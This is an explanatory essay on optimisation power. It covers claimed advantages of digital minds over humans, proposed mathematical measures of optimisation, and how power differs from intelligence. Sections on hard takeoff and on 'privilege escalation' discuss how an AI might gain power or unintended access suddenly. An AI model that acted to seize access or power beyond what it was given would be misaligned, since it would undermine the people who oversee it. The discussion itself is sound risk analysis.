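# Optimisation power and the advantages an artificial mind could have over human minds

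## What advantages over human minds have been claimed for artificial ones?

Optimisation power is an agent's general ability to achieve its goals. A person has some, a large company usually has more, and a machine that pursued goals would have some too. Since at least the 1990s, philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether machines could end up with more of it than humanity has. They often start by imagining a machine that matches a person at every mental task, then ask why it would not remain just one more capable worker among billions.

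The usual answer is that an artificial mind would still be software. Its owners, or the machine itself, could move it to a faster computer, run a thousand copies of it or rewrite parts of it, none of which can be done to a brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) how quickly machines would pass the human level once they had reached it. Yudkowsky (2002) pointed out several advantages that minds in general could have over evolved ones. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) was probably the first systematic survey to group such claims under a few headings.

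Sotala uses "digital mind" to mean a mind that runs on a computer. It could be an upload, a hypothetical mind that was once human and now runs as software closely replicating a particular brain. It could also be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which engineers would build on principles of computer science and which might have little in common with human psychology. Calling something a digital mind does not imply that it is or isn't conscious. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, say only that some digital minds might be sentient.

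The most familiar AI systems today are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues and can use this ability to answer questions or write computer code. A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. Its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. A company can load the same weights onto many machines, and each running copy is called an instance. Computing work is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a computer's speed in FLOP per second. Sotala collected estimates of the speed a digital mind would need, ranging from 10^11 FLOP per second for an efficient design to 10^25 for an upload. This spread of fourteen orders of magnitude suggests that very little was known about the speed required.

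### Why researchers drew up the lists

The subject grew out of research on risk. Sotala was a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He reasoned that human preferences are complex and people understand them poorly, so of all the goals a mind could have, probably only a very narrow set would, if achieved, produce a world that people liked. If digital minds had goals very different from ours and, as a group, more optimisation power than humanity, most people would probably consider the outcome very bad. The argument depends on this difference in power, but it doesn't require the machines to be malicious or any single machine to outwit everyone. Sotala listed the advantages to find out where such a difference could come from.

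Writers also disagree about how quickly an artificial mind might pull ahead of human ones. Some that Sotala cites describe a "hard takeoff", in which an AI gains advantages and influence before people have time to react. He accepts a takeoff of weeks or hours as a conservative assumption for planning, since it leaves the least time to prepare. But he thinks the debate over hard takeoffs has drawn attention away from slower dangers, such as digital minds that stay fairly weak for a long time until a hardware or software breakthrough makes them much stronger.

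In a post about the paper for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher called the strong form of the claim the "Decisive Advantage Thesis". Sotala's own conclusion is weaker, since he writes that digital minds "potentially" have these advantages and leaves open how far they could realise them.

### Four groups of advantages

Sotala defines an advantage as a factor that may lead digital minds to accumulate more optimisation power than humans. Allies and resources add to an agent's optimisation power, as does the ability to get more of them, so a mind no smarter than a person could still have an advantage if it could copy itself easily. He defines a disadvantage as the reverse but does not survey disadvantages and mentions them only in passing. For instance, he notes that mass copying could push wages down to the cost of running the hardware, which might hurt uploads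 who cooperate no better than people do.

He sorts the advantages into four groups: hardware, self-improvement, cooperation and human handicaps. He counts as a hardware advantage any computing resources beyond those of the smallest computer that would give a digital mind roughly the processing power and memory of a human brain. Faster step-by-step (serial) computation would let the mind think faster, and more simultaneous (parallel) computation might let it consider more things at once.

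A mind with access to its own source code could improve itself. It could replace its algorithms with better ones, or design new mental modules, which are parts of a mind that each specialise in one kind of information, as human vision does. It could also change its own motivation so that boredom and procrastination no longer held it back.

Some advantages come from cooperation among many artificial minds. Copying a mind costs little beyond the hardware that runs the copy. Copies could share a single set of goals and would then have no reason to cheat one another. They might also misunderstand each other less than people do, and exchange far more information at a time. A mind that had mastered a skill could give it to the others as a ready-made module.

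Human handicaps are faults in our thinking that a digital mind might lack. Sotala's examples include mental shortcuts that fail in modern conditions, the tendency to picture every other mind as human, and beliefs that people hold because they are socially useful. Unlike the other advantages, the absence of these faults gives the machine no new ability. It counts as an advantage only if the machine's makers do not pass the same faults on.

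Much of this depends on two questions that Sotala raises at the end of his survey, how fast hardware improves and how modifiable minds are. The processing-power advantage consists entirely of faster hardware, which would also strengthen copying, communication, the design of new modules and the correction of biases. Faster hardware is also the clearest reason why machines might not stay level with humans. If hardware progress stopped just when digital minds matched humanity, the balance would last only until the next breakthrough, and physics seems to leave plenty of room for one. Sotala cites an estimate that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could in principle carry out 10^40 operations per second. There could also be a "hardware overhang", in which software develops more slowly than hardware and the first digital minds start with much more computing power than they need.

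Modifiability is harder to quantify. If general intelligence can be explained by a compact theory, like relativity, then a mind that grasped the theory could redesign itself. If intelligence is closer to a "swiss army knife" of special tricks, improvement might be difficult and slow, although trial and error among related designs would remain possible. Sotala lists parallel power, new modules, freedom from bias, cooperation, communication and the transfer of skills as advantages that depend, to differing degrees, on minds being easy to understand and change. Serial speed and copying are not on that list, and they look like the safest of his claims because they could hold even for a mind that nobody understood.

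### A second list

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists five hardware advantages and five software advantages, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. Most of its content overlaps with Sotala's list, but Bostrom divides it up differently.

| Advantage | Sotala | Bostrom, in AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Faster computation | Hardware | Hardware |
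| More computation in parallel | Hardware | Hardware |
| Larger memory | Hardware | Hardware |
| Faster signals inside the mind | Not a separate item | Hardware |
| Reliability and long life | Only fatigue, under self-improvement | Hardware |
| Editing the mind, better algorithms | Self-improvement | Software |
| New mental modules | Self-improvement | Software |
| Control over one's own motivation | Self-improvement | Not a separate item |
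| Copying | Cooperation | Software |
| Shared goals among copies | Cooperation | Software |
| Clearer communication between minds | Cooperation | Not a separate item |
| Sharing of skills and memories | Cooperation | Software |
| Freedom from human biases | Human handicaps | Not a separate item |

The largest difference is that Bostrom has no heading for human biases. His list covers what digital machinery could do better than neurons. For example, he treats fatigue as a limitation of brains, which tire after a few hours while microprocessors do not. Sotala treats it as a problem of motivation, which an upload could escape by reverting to a copy of itself saved while it was rested.

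Bostrom and Sotala also differ over who does the editing. Bostrom's example is an experimenter who adds neurons to one region of an emulated brain to see what happens, while Sotala mostly considers a digital mind that changes itself. An engineer's edit could make the next system more capable without giving the present one any power over its own design, so evidence that engineers can edit a system is not necessarily evidence that it can edit itself.

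The overlap between the lists is weaker support than it may seem, because Sotala repeatedly cites earlier work by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and all three belonged to the same small field. Neither list reports a test on a digital mind, because none existed. The support comes from brain science, computer hardware and economics, and some of this evidence favoured the brain at the time. Bostrom conceded in 2014 that the brain's computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers, though the best supercomputers had come within the range of plausible estimates for a brain.

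### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In an essay for the online magazine Edge, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. He distinguished three forms in his 2014 book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence, as EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines it, consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", as EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* puts it. The usual analogy for this last form is the gap between people and other animals.

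*Superintelligence 5*, a guide to this chapter for an online reading group, illustrates the three forms with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Bostrom thought the forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks that each is good at from the outset, but have the same "indirect reach", since each could eventually bring about the others. Thinking speed leads most clearly to the speed form, copying and cooperation to the collective form, and new modules and algorithms to the quality form. In the essay for Edge, Bostrom suggested that better architecture and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, might matter more than processing power and memory.

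The forms are not interchangeable in the short run. In the guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a single fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. A collective has to split a task into parts and spend effort on communication between them. It may gain from a diversity of knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could also vary its approach over time.

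Every advantage that comes from having more minds depends on how much the extra minds add, and readers of *Superintelligence 5* argued about this. One commenter used a count of significant advances on four lists to claim that advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised, with new work appearing faster than the community can notice it. Another, who had worked on graphene, replied that the early experiments in that field were simple and each later one was much harder than the last. On that account, more researchers do help, but the easy discoveries run out. A third participant observed that both explanations fit the known facts, which seems right. The count was unpublished at the time and proves little by itself. Still, nobody in the exchange could show that a thousand times as many minds would produce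 close to a thousand times the results.

Another objection is that a kind of collective superintelligence has existed for centuries. Sotala attributes to Bach (2010) the argument that corporations, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AGI would add to their power without changing its nature. Sotala answers that an organisation can increase its parallel capacity by adding people, but cannot make its members think faster or design new mental modules for them. Organisations also lose efficiency as they grow, and small interest groups inside them can take over their goals. This reply is good on serial speed but less convincing on cooperation, where he says that organisations can enjoy none of the advantages open to digital minds. Firms do pass on skills and align their staff to some extent, though slowly and badly, and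 it is disputed whether digital minds would do much better.

### Lists older than the systems

Sotala and Bostrom were describing hypothetical minds, several years before today's large language models existed and when human-level AI seemed far off to most of their colleagues. Sotala reports a survey at a 2009 AGI conference in which the median respondent gave an even chance that a machine could pass third grade by 2030.

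Language models have only some of the claimed advantages. They can be copied much as expected, since a new instance needs only the weights and a machine to run them. Sotala supposed that engineers could deliberately build an AGI to be easy to understand and modify, and that it might read its own design documents. But no such document explains how a language model does what it does, because training, rather than a programmer, sets its billions of weights. A system that learns from human writing may also learn human errors, which casts doubt on all the advantages said to come from lacking human handicaps.

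The older claims nevertheless appear in current arguments with little change. Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* lists the ability to work without sleep or breaks, and probably to self-replicate, among the strengths of an automated AI researcher. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) mainly argues that feedback loops from such research could overcome diminishing returns and significantly speed up AI progress. Each of these claims needs testing against existing systems, since a model that is trivial to copy may still be very hard to understand.

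## How can optimisation power be measured?

Anyone who claims that machines could have more optimisation power than humanity is comparing two amounts, and "general ability to achieve goals" is too vague a phrase to compare them with. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a unit in his blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He asks how likely it is that things would have turned out this well for the agent if nobody had been trying. (Bostrom later used the same phrase for something else, the design effort that goes into improving a system.)

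The calculation needs the agent's preference ordering, a ranking of all possible outcomes from worst to best. It also needs a baseline distribution, the probabilities that the outcomes would have if the agent did nothing or acted at random. One then takes the outcome x that actually happened and adds up the baseline probabilities of x and of every outcome that the agent ranks at least as high. Minus the base-2 logarithm of that total is the agent's optimisation power in bits:

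OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Matt MacDermott and a co-author give a small example in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023). Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and the agent gets the second best. Two of the eight, or a quarter of the total probability, are at least that good, so the agent scores 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. The score rises by one bit each time the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved halves.

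The measure still works when an agent ranks some outcomes equally. If an agent tosses three coins and cares only about the number of heads, three heads score 3 bits. Two heads score only 1 bit, because half of the eight possible results have two or more heads.

Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the probabilities involved quickly become tiny. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. On a logarithmic scale, a one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits. Scores also add across independent tasks. An agent that reaches the top quarter in one task and the top eighth in another has achieved a 1-in-32 result, which scores 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

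When an action has uncertain results, MacDermott and his co-author score it by the average number of bits over those results. Averaging matters because a single score can't distinguish skill from luck. One in 1,024 random attempts will score 10 bits or more by chance.

### Entropy and surprise

Yudkowsky connects the score with entropy, a measure of disorder or uncertainty that physicists also count in bits. He imagines a switch that determines whether the world survives, and an agent that does not know which way it is set. When the agent forces the switch into the right position, it removes one bit of entropy from the switch. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so that bit has to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. The agent cares about the switch and not the photon, so the world has become more ordered relative to its preferences. The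 agent can make this trade only because its preferences separate what it cares about from everything else.

Optimisation power is analogous to entropy, but the usual rule for combining entropies does not suit it. That rule adds bits for uncertainty about which outcome will happen, and this uncertainty does not make an agent better at getting what it wants. Suppose an agent has an even chance of reaching the best or the fourth best of eight equally likely outcomes, which score 3 bits and 1 bit respectively. The average is 2 bits, but the entropy rule would add another bit for the uncertainty, so the gamble would score as much as reaching the best outcome for certain.

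The score also measures how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimiser. A very high score is therefore evidence that something was optimising. But an observer who may choose the preferences after seeing the outcome can find an optimiser anywhere. Thirty coin tosses always produce some sequence, and a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that assuming a goal is justified only if it shortens the description of what happens by more than the length of describing the goal and the mind's power. The coin tosses fail this test, because it takes 30 bits to name the sequence that the mind is supposed to want. For the same reason, there is no need to say that a coin which always lands heads wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" is a shorter explanation.

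One reader of the post pointed out that the score uses the probability of doing at least this well by chance, much like a p-value, whereas Bayesian reasoning compares how probable the actual outcome is with and without an optimiser. If any optimiser would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there wasn't one, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The reader accepted that the score works as a shortcut if an optimiser is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. That is a strong assumption, so a high score is better seen as a reason to look for an optimiser than as proof of one.

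### An odd zero point

The minimum score is 0 bits, and only the worst outcome gets it, so an agent that does nothing will usually get a positive score. An agent that picks one of eight equally likely outcomes at random scores 1.09 bits on average. With a continuous range of outcomes, the average is about 1.44 bits, because the probability of doing at least as well as a randomly drawn outcome is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the average of −log₂ over that range is 1/ln 2.

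In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Alex Altair, who works on the theory of agents, says he feels that this measure should give an average state a score of zero and the worst state a negative score. He therefore treats the score as something like voltage, where only differences matter. He calls the score of a single state its "absolute optimization" and the change in score between two states "relative optimization". A system that moves from the median state to the top eighth goes from 1 bit to 3, so its relative optimization is 2 bits. If a system moves down the ranking, its relative optimization is negative.

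This offset hardly matters for scores of hundreds of bits, but it matters a good deal for small scores, since a score of 1 bit may mean that nobody was optimising at all.

### Hard goals and easy ones

An easy task can get a high score. In the comments on the 2008 post, one reader compared two ways of filling a file with ten million bits. The first is to make all the bits identical. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible files qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to make a file that plays as a nice-sounding song. Far more files would qualify, so the score is lower, even though making a good song takes more work than writing the few lines of code that produce identical bits.

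Yudkowsky replied that identical bits are harder to find for someone who guesses at random and learns only whether each guess was right. People find the task easy because they immediately see a short program that solves it. In his view, how impressive a solution seems to people is a more complicated quantity that depends on how people search. He makes a similar point about the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers' single effort helped in every game, but the program itself has to search for good moves in each new game.

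The reply is consistent, but hardly any real agent uses random guessing, so the number of bits does not measure how much effort or ability a task takes. Another commenter complained that the measure leaves out the number of trials and seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem space. Suppose an agent wants to print the smallest non-negative whole number it can, so it prints 0. If every number that fits on the printer is equally likely in the baseline, the agent scores 33 bits on a ten-digit printer and 66 bits on a twenty-digit one, although it has done the same thing. Dividing the score by the resources used would change what it measures, but would not remove this dependence on the size of the space.

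Modest goals create the opposite problem. One commenter imagined an AI that wants only to stop a particular coin from landing heads on its next toss. It might vaporise the coin, then build an enormous structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin is gone. It would still score no more than 1 bit, because the coin had about an even chance of not landing heads anyway. One can defend this score as correct for what the measure is meant to capture, because everything the agent did beyond preventing heads was irrelevant to its preferences.

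This defence fails if one reads the score as a measure of danger or general capability. The score depends on what an agent wants as well as what it can do, and an agent with modest wants can have enormous abilities. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised the related case of a person who is perfectly happy watching television at home. If that state is at the top of the person's ranking, their score could be very high, but it seems wrong to credit them with a lot of power for watching television. Yudkowsky noted that it is more natural to speak of optimised performance on many problems than on one.

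### Leaving the agent out of the baseline

Much of the difficulty lies in choosing the baseline distribution. Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents, illustrates this with Yudkowsky's example of a friend who drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any single turn but can predict that they will arrive. Scoring the friend's optimisation power means comparing the journey with a baseline in which the car turns at random at every junction. The visitor's beliefs don't match that baseline, because the visitor knows the driver is capable and so expects to reach the airport whichever way the car turns.

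So the baseline has to exclude knowledge of the driver while keeping everything else the visitor knows. Demski thinks this is clear enough in many cases but not in general, because one must already be able to distinguish the agent from its surroundings. He concludes that the measure works as a check on agents already found, not as a way of finding them. This limit is tolerable when comparing people with machines, since we usually know which computer we mean, but it is a harder problem for a company whose staff and software work together.

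A measure based on probability must also specify whose probabilities to use. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that learning more about how an agent works makes its results less surprising, which seems to make it less of an optimiser, so someone who knew everything would find no optimisers. Altair replied that the measure is always based on how surprising the result would be if no optimiser were present. An observer who knows about the optimiser will expect it to succeed, but the measure doesn't use that expectation.

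Another commenter illustrated the problem with two buttons side by side. One produces the world the agent ranks highest, and the other produces a taco. Both take the same effort to press, but their scores could be vastly different. A baseline that took the buttons into account would reduce the difference, since both outcomes are now easy to reach by accident. Similarly, a taco is more probable in Berkeley than in a desert. But deciding how probable an outcome is in a given place is close to deciding how hard it is to achieve there, which is what the measure was supposed to determine. This seems to be the most serious objection to the baseline. The number of bits depends on who specifies the baseline, so a score means very little unless the baseline is stated.

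### How much better is better?

A ranking shows which of two outcomes an agent prefers, but not by how much. A utility function shows both by giving each outcome a number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices between gambles meet some weak conditions of rationality, the agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the agent's choices.

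MacDermott and his co-author thought that a good measure should use this information. Getting the second best of three outcomes seems a larger achievement if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. Altair disagreed in the comments, arguing that an agent needs utilities to choose between actions with uncertain results, but optimisation itself needs only a ranking. Natural selection, for example, does not calculate how much better one mutation is than another.

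In a follow-up later in 2023, MacDermott and his co-author gave an example against measuring optimisation by the ranking of outcomes alone. Three outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4, are equally likely under the baseline. An action that guarantees the 3 scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits, because two of the three outcomes are at least that good. Another action leads to the 0 or the 4 with equal probability. The 0 scores 0 bits and the 4 scores −log₂(1/3), or 1.58 bits, so the average is 0.79 bits. The second action gets the higher score even though its expected utility is 2, which is lower than both the first action's 3 and the baseline's 7/3.

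The obvious fix is to weight the probabilities by utility. In their first post, the pair tried measuring the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with the worst outcome's utility set to zero. This measure is unaffected by changes to the zero point or unit of utility, but it still scores the coin toss higher, at 0.40 bits to 0.

It also depends on the worst outcome, even when that outcome can never happen and so should not affect the score. In the example, adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −96 raises the score for the 4 from 0.81 to 1.56 bits. The post describes this flaw as making scores arbitrarily low, but under the formula in the follow-up, a bad enough impossible outcome brings the scores back towards Yudkowsky's original ones.

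In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth described optimising the world as bringing it into states that take fewer bits to describe, using a code that gives better states shorter descriptions. He showed that this is equivalent to maximising expected utility. In the base-2 version that MacDermott and his co-author worked out, each additional unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. In the example, the certain 3 shortens the expected description by 0.67 bits compared with the baseline, and the coin toss lengthens it by 0.33 bits.

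The order is now right, but these bits are just units of utility. Doubling all the utilities changes nothing about what the agent wants, yet the certain 3 would then save 1.33 bits. Wentworth's result is a useful way to think about what optimisers do to the world, but it can't serve as a scale for comparing them until someone sets the unit.

### Six requirements and a disappointing theorem

MacDermott and his co-author hoped to do for optimisation what Claude Shannon had done for information, which was a vague idea until he found a way to measure it in bits. In the follow-up they listed six formal requirements for a measure that compares the results of an action with a baseline:

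- Small changes in the baseline, the results or the utilities change the score only slightly (continuity).
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number does not change the score.
- Adding the same constant to all utilities does not change it either.
- An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero.
- Of two actions, the one with higher expected utility scores higher (strict monotonicity).
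- If chance decides which of two actions the agent takes, the score is the average of their two scores, weighted by their probabilities (convex-linearity).

They added an informal seventh requirement, that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". It should lead to insights that are hard to get directly from utility functions.

Yudkowsky's measure meets the two requirements about zero and unit, because it uses only the ranking, and it meets convex-linearity. It fails the other three. The coin toss above breaks strict monotonicity, and the positive scores for random draws break the rule about zero. Continuity fails because the score jumps when two outcomes become tied. If the utility of the middle outcome rises gradually from 3 to 4, the score for getting the top outcome stays at 1.58 bits until the two utilities are equal, then drops to 0.58.

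The pair then proved that a measure meets all six requirements if and only if it is expected utility with a particular choice of zero and unit. Convex-linearity means the score of an action must be an average of the scores for its outcomes. Strict monotonicity means these outcome scores rank every gamble exactly as the utility function does. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two functions that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their zero and unit. The fourth requirement then fixes the zero at the expected utility of the baseline.

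A simple measure of this kind subtracts the baseline's expected utility from the action's and divides by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. The action with a certain utility of 3 then scores (3 − 7/3)/4, or about 0.17, and the coin toss scores −0.08. These scores are sensible, but they are not in bits and add no information beyond the utilities themselves.

The theorem does not quite rule out a useful measure. The unit may depend on the baseline and the utilities in complicated ways, and MacDermott and his co-author left open whether some clever choice of unit would be interesting, though they took the result as moderately strong evidence against it. The requirements themselves are also open to doubt. A commenter asked why getting away with robbery should count as less optimisation than getting a menial job, just because the job pays more. The pair agreed that this objection was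 reasonable if optimisation is about how difficult a result is to achieve, but their own intuition was that only useful results deserve credit. The fourth and fifth requirements build in that intuition, and they are much of the reason the measure turns back into expected utility.

### The least disturbance that does as well

The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up convex-linearity. His proposal starts with a measure of how much an action changes the probabilities of outcomes, whether for better or worse. The optimisation in an action is then the smallest change to the baseline that would have achieved at least the same expected utility. An agent that changes the world drastically for a small benefit is credited only with the small change that would have been enough to achieve it.

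MacDermott and his co-author measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, in bits, of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a baseline p and an alternative q, it is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over all outcomes, which is zero when the two are the same. If an action raises expected utility, its score is the smallest divergence between the baseline and any distribution with at least as much expected utility as the action produces. If the action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the smallest change to the action's distribution of outcomes that would bring expected utility back up to the baseline's level.

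In the running example, the baseline gives each outcome a probability of one third. The nearest distribution with an expected utility of 3 gives the outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Its divergence from the baseline, 0.14 bits, is the score for getting 3 for certain. The coin toss scores −0.02 bits.

| Measure | A certain 3 | A coin toss between 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3 | 2 |
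| Yudkowsky's bits | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Bits weighted by utility | 0 | 0.40 |
| Bits saved in Wentworth's code | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Gain in utility divided by the full range | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Garrabrant's bits | 0.14 | −0.02 |

Garrabrant's measure meets the first five requirements. It also gives higher scores for reliability, so the extra checks made by the AI that cares about one coin now raise its score. The AI scores about 4 bits if it makes it 99.9% certain that the coin will not land heads, and about 9 bits if it raises that certainty to 99.9999%.

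A drawback is that certainty of the best outcome scores infinity, however easy the task, whenever the baseline gives any worse outcome some chance. Nor can an action's score be calculated by averaging scores for its individual possible outcomes. MacDermott and his co-author compared this to having entropy without information, and thought that people who did not care for the analogy with Shannon's theory might not mind. The measure still needs a baseline, so Demski's problem still applies. It also needs a utility function, which is harder to establish than a ranking.

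### Optimisation as movement

Some researchers look at how a whole system changes over time, instead of scoring an agent against a world without it. Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. He gives the example of a program that finds the square root of two by improving an estimate step by step. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct it and the program still reaches the same answer. Builders working on a house also form an optimising system, because they will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. A satellite is not an optimising system, because it does not tend to return to its old orbit after a nudge.

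Flint judges an optimiser by its robustness to disturbance, whereas Yudkowsky judges it by how improbable its result is. By Flint's standard, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimiser. Adding a robot that can lift the ball over barriers makes the system a stronger optimiser because it can withstand many more kinds of disturbance, even though the ball ends up in the same place. Flint also asks whether the part that does the optimising can be separated from the part it acts on, and whether a tiny change could give the system a new target. Altering a few memory cells could give a robot a new goal, but it would be hard to give a tree a new leaf shape because one would have to change the genes in all its cells.

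This approach removes the need to imagine the world without the agent, and it fits the everyday sense that a capable person gets things done despite setbacks. But Flint does not offer one overall number. One could disturb a system in many directions, and there is no obvious rule for weighing resistance to one kind of disturbance against resistance to another.

Altair combines the idea of movement with Yudkowsky's measurement in bits. He says optimisation happens when a system's state moves up an ordering over time, and the ordering need not reflect anyone's preferences. For example, space probes rolling to the bottom of a crater count as optimisation if their states are ranked by depth. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), he also compares a system's gain with the average gain from other starting points, to exclude drift that would have happened anyway. He suggests reserving the word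 "power" for bits per unit of time, as in physics.

The same draft describes a way to look for the optimiser inside a system. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, a pattern called a glider gun keeps producing small moving shapes. One could change each cell in turn, run the grid for 1,000 steps and count the shapes. If changing a cell destroys the output, that cell is probably part of the optimiser. This might eventually help with Demski's problem of drawing a line around the agent, but Altair had not yet run the test. He also admits that changing a cell outside the gun could send a stray pattern into it and destroy it.

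This definition is very broad. One reader suspected that it would count solar flares as optimisers, and Altair agreed that it probably would. *Defining optimization*, a page on the research wiki of the group Dovetail, likewise counts any simple system that settles into a stable state, and adds that agents are the more interesting kind of optimiser. That seems reasonable, but it means that a definition of optimisation leaves out most of what is needed to describe capable minds.

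### No agreed measure

The question has long been open. In the online discussion *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a contributor asked whether there was an agreed, fully defined measure. Someone replied that Yudkowsky's measure was of little practical use and recommended intelligence tests for AI programs instead.

Later work has made the choices clearer without settling them. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that a ranking alone can't compare two agents whose results are uncertain. Suppose one agent has an even chance of reaching the best or the third-best state, while another usually reaches the second-best and otherwise the fourth-best. Which is the better optimiser depends on how much better each state is than the next, which the ranking doesn't show. Altair's bits could provide the missing numbers, but then the agents would simply be maximising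 a numerical reward and, according to the post, the ranking would probably add little. Even without uncertainty, someone has to decide whether to score a system after a day or a century, and whether a temporary decline counts against it.

None of these proposals has won general acceptance. Altair complained in 2023 that researchers had no agreed framework and used the terms inconsistently, and according to Dovetail's wiki, the terminology "has not yet settled down". Yudkowsky never expected people to calculate exact scores for most real problems. He offered the measure as an ideal, like exact Bayesian reasoning, which nobody can carry out in full.

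Measuring the optimisation power of people and machines in bits is most useful on a narrow task where everyone can agree on how to rank the results and can estimate the baseline from random attempts. If a person finds a solution in the top thousandth and a program finds one in the top millionth, the program is about 10 bits ahead on that task. No such figure exists for humanity as a whole, because people do not share a single ranking of outcomes and nobody knows what the world would look like if everyone acted at random.

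## Is a more powerful optimiser a more intelligent one?

Suppose a fool learns the eight-digit code to an account that holds a fortune. Someone guessing at random would open the account about once in a hundred million tries, so getting in scores about 27 bits on Yudkowsky's scale. The money then lets the fool reach many goals that were far beyond him before. He has become a more powerful optimiser, but his reasoning hasn't improved.

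Much of the power that people hold is what *intelligence as privilege escalation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls "keyholder" power. A rich man can move money because banks and companies respond to his passwords, his signature and his identity documents. A post on the EA Forum, *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, makes a similar argument about politics. A president is powerful because the government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate, not because he has an exceptional brain.

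Intelligence can still help an agent gain power. In computer security, "privilege escalation" means gaining access that nobody intended to give, and the LessWrong post treats intelligence as a general ability to do this. Its author suspects that a machine much smarter than everyone else could gain power very suddenly, but notes that people who already have assets find it easiest to get more, and isn't sure that any individual has ever made such a drastic jump. It may also become harder as more of the world is secured against unauthorised access. These doubts are based on contests between people of roughly similar intelligence, so they are weak evidence about a machine far outside that range. A machine also may not need to bypass any security, since a company that gives an AI system its passwords makes the system more powerful without making it more intelligent.

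### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky tried to separate intelligence from power in *Optimization* (2008). He suggested dividing a system's optimisation power by the resources it used, so that intelligence means efficient optimisation. He was partly reacting to an AI researcher who had proposed measuring a machine's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky counted all three as resources the machine uses. He compared the proposal to measuring a programmer's output by lines of code, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had pointed out are something the programmer uses up.

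Dividing optimisation power by the resources used explains why Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid even though it produced butterflies, which no engineer can build. Evolution needed billions of years and a planet full of organisms. Human engineers use far less time and material, and he thinks that with as much of both as evolution had, they would make products overwhelmingly better than anything in biology.

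His full definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes systems that do well in only one field. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) he explains why skill at chess is not enough. Plucking the opponent's queen off the board is illegal in chess, but in real life that sort of move may be a creative solution, and a definition confined to one set of rules would miss it.

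Sotala counts allies and resources towards optimisation power. He defines intelligence as the part of that power that comes from mental faculties, an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and doesn't divide the power by anything. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, use "optimization power" for something close to what Sotala calls intelligence. They wanted a term without flattering associations, because laypeople tend to link intelligence with good traits such as honesty. A machine that is very good at achieving its goals need not be honest or modest, so they call it a "superoptimizer".

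The choice of definition matters when someone gives an AI more hardware. If the AI moves to a computer with ten times as many processors and gets more done, its optimisation power has risen. Its intelligence in Yudkowsky's sense may have stayed the same or fallen, because his definition divides optimisation power by the resources used, which are now ten times larger. An algorithm that gets more done on the same computer would raise both.

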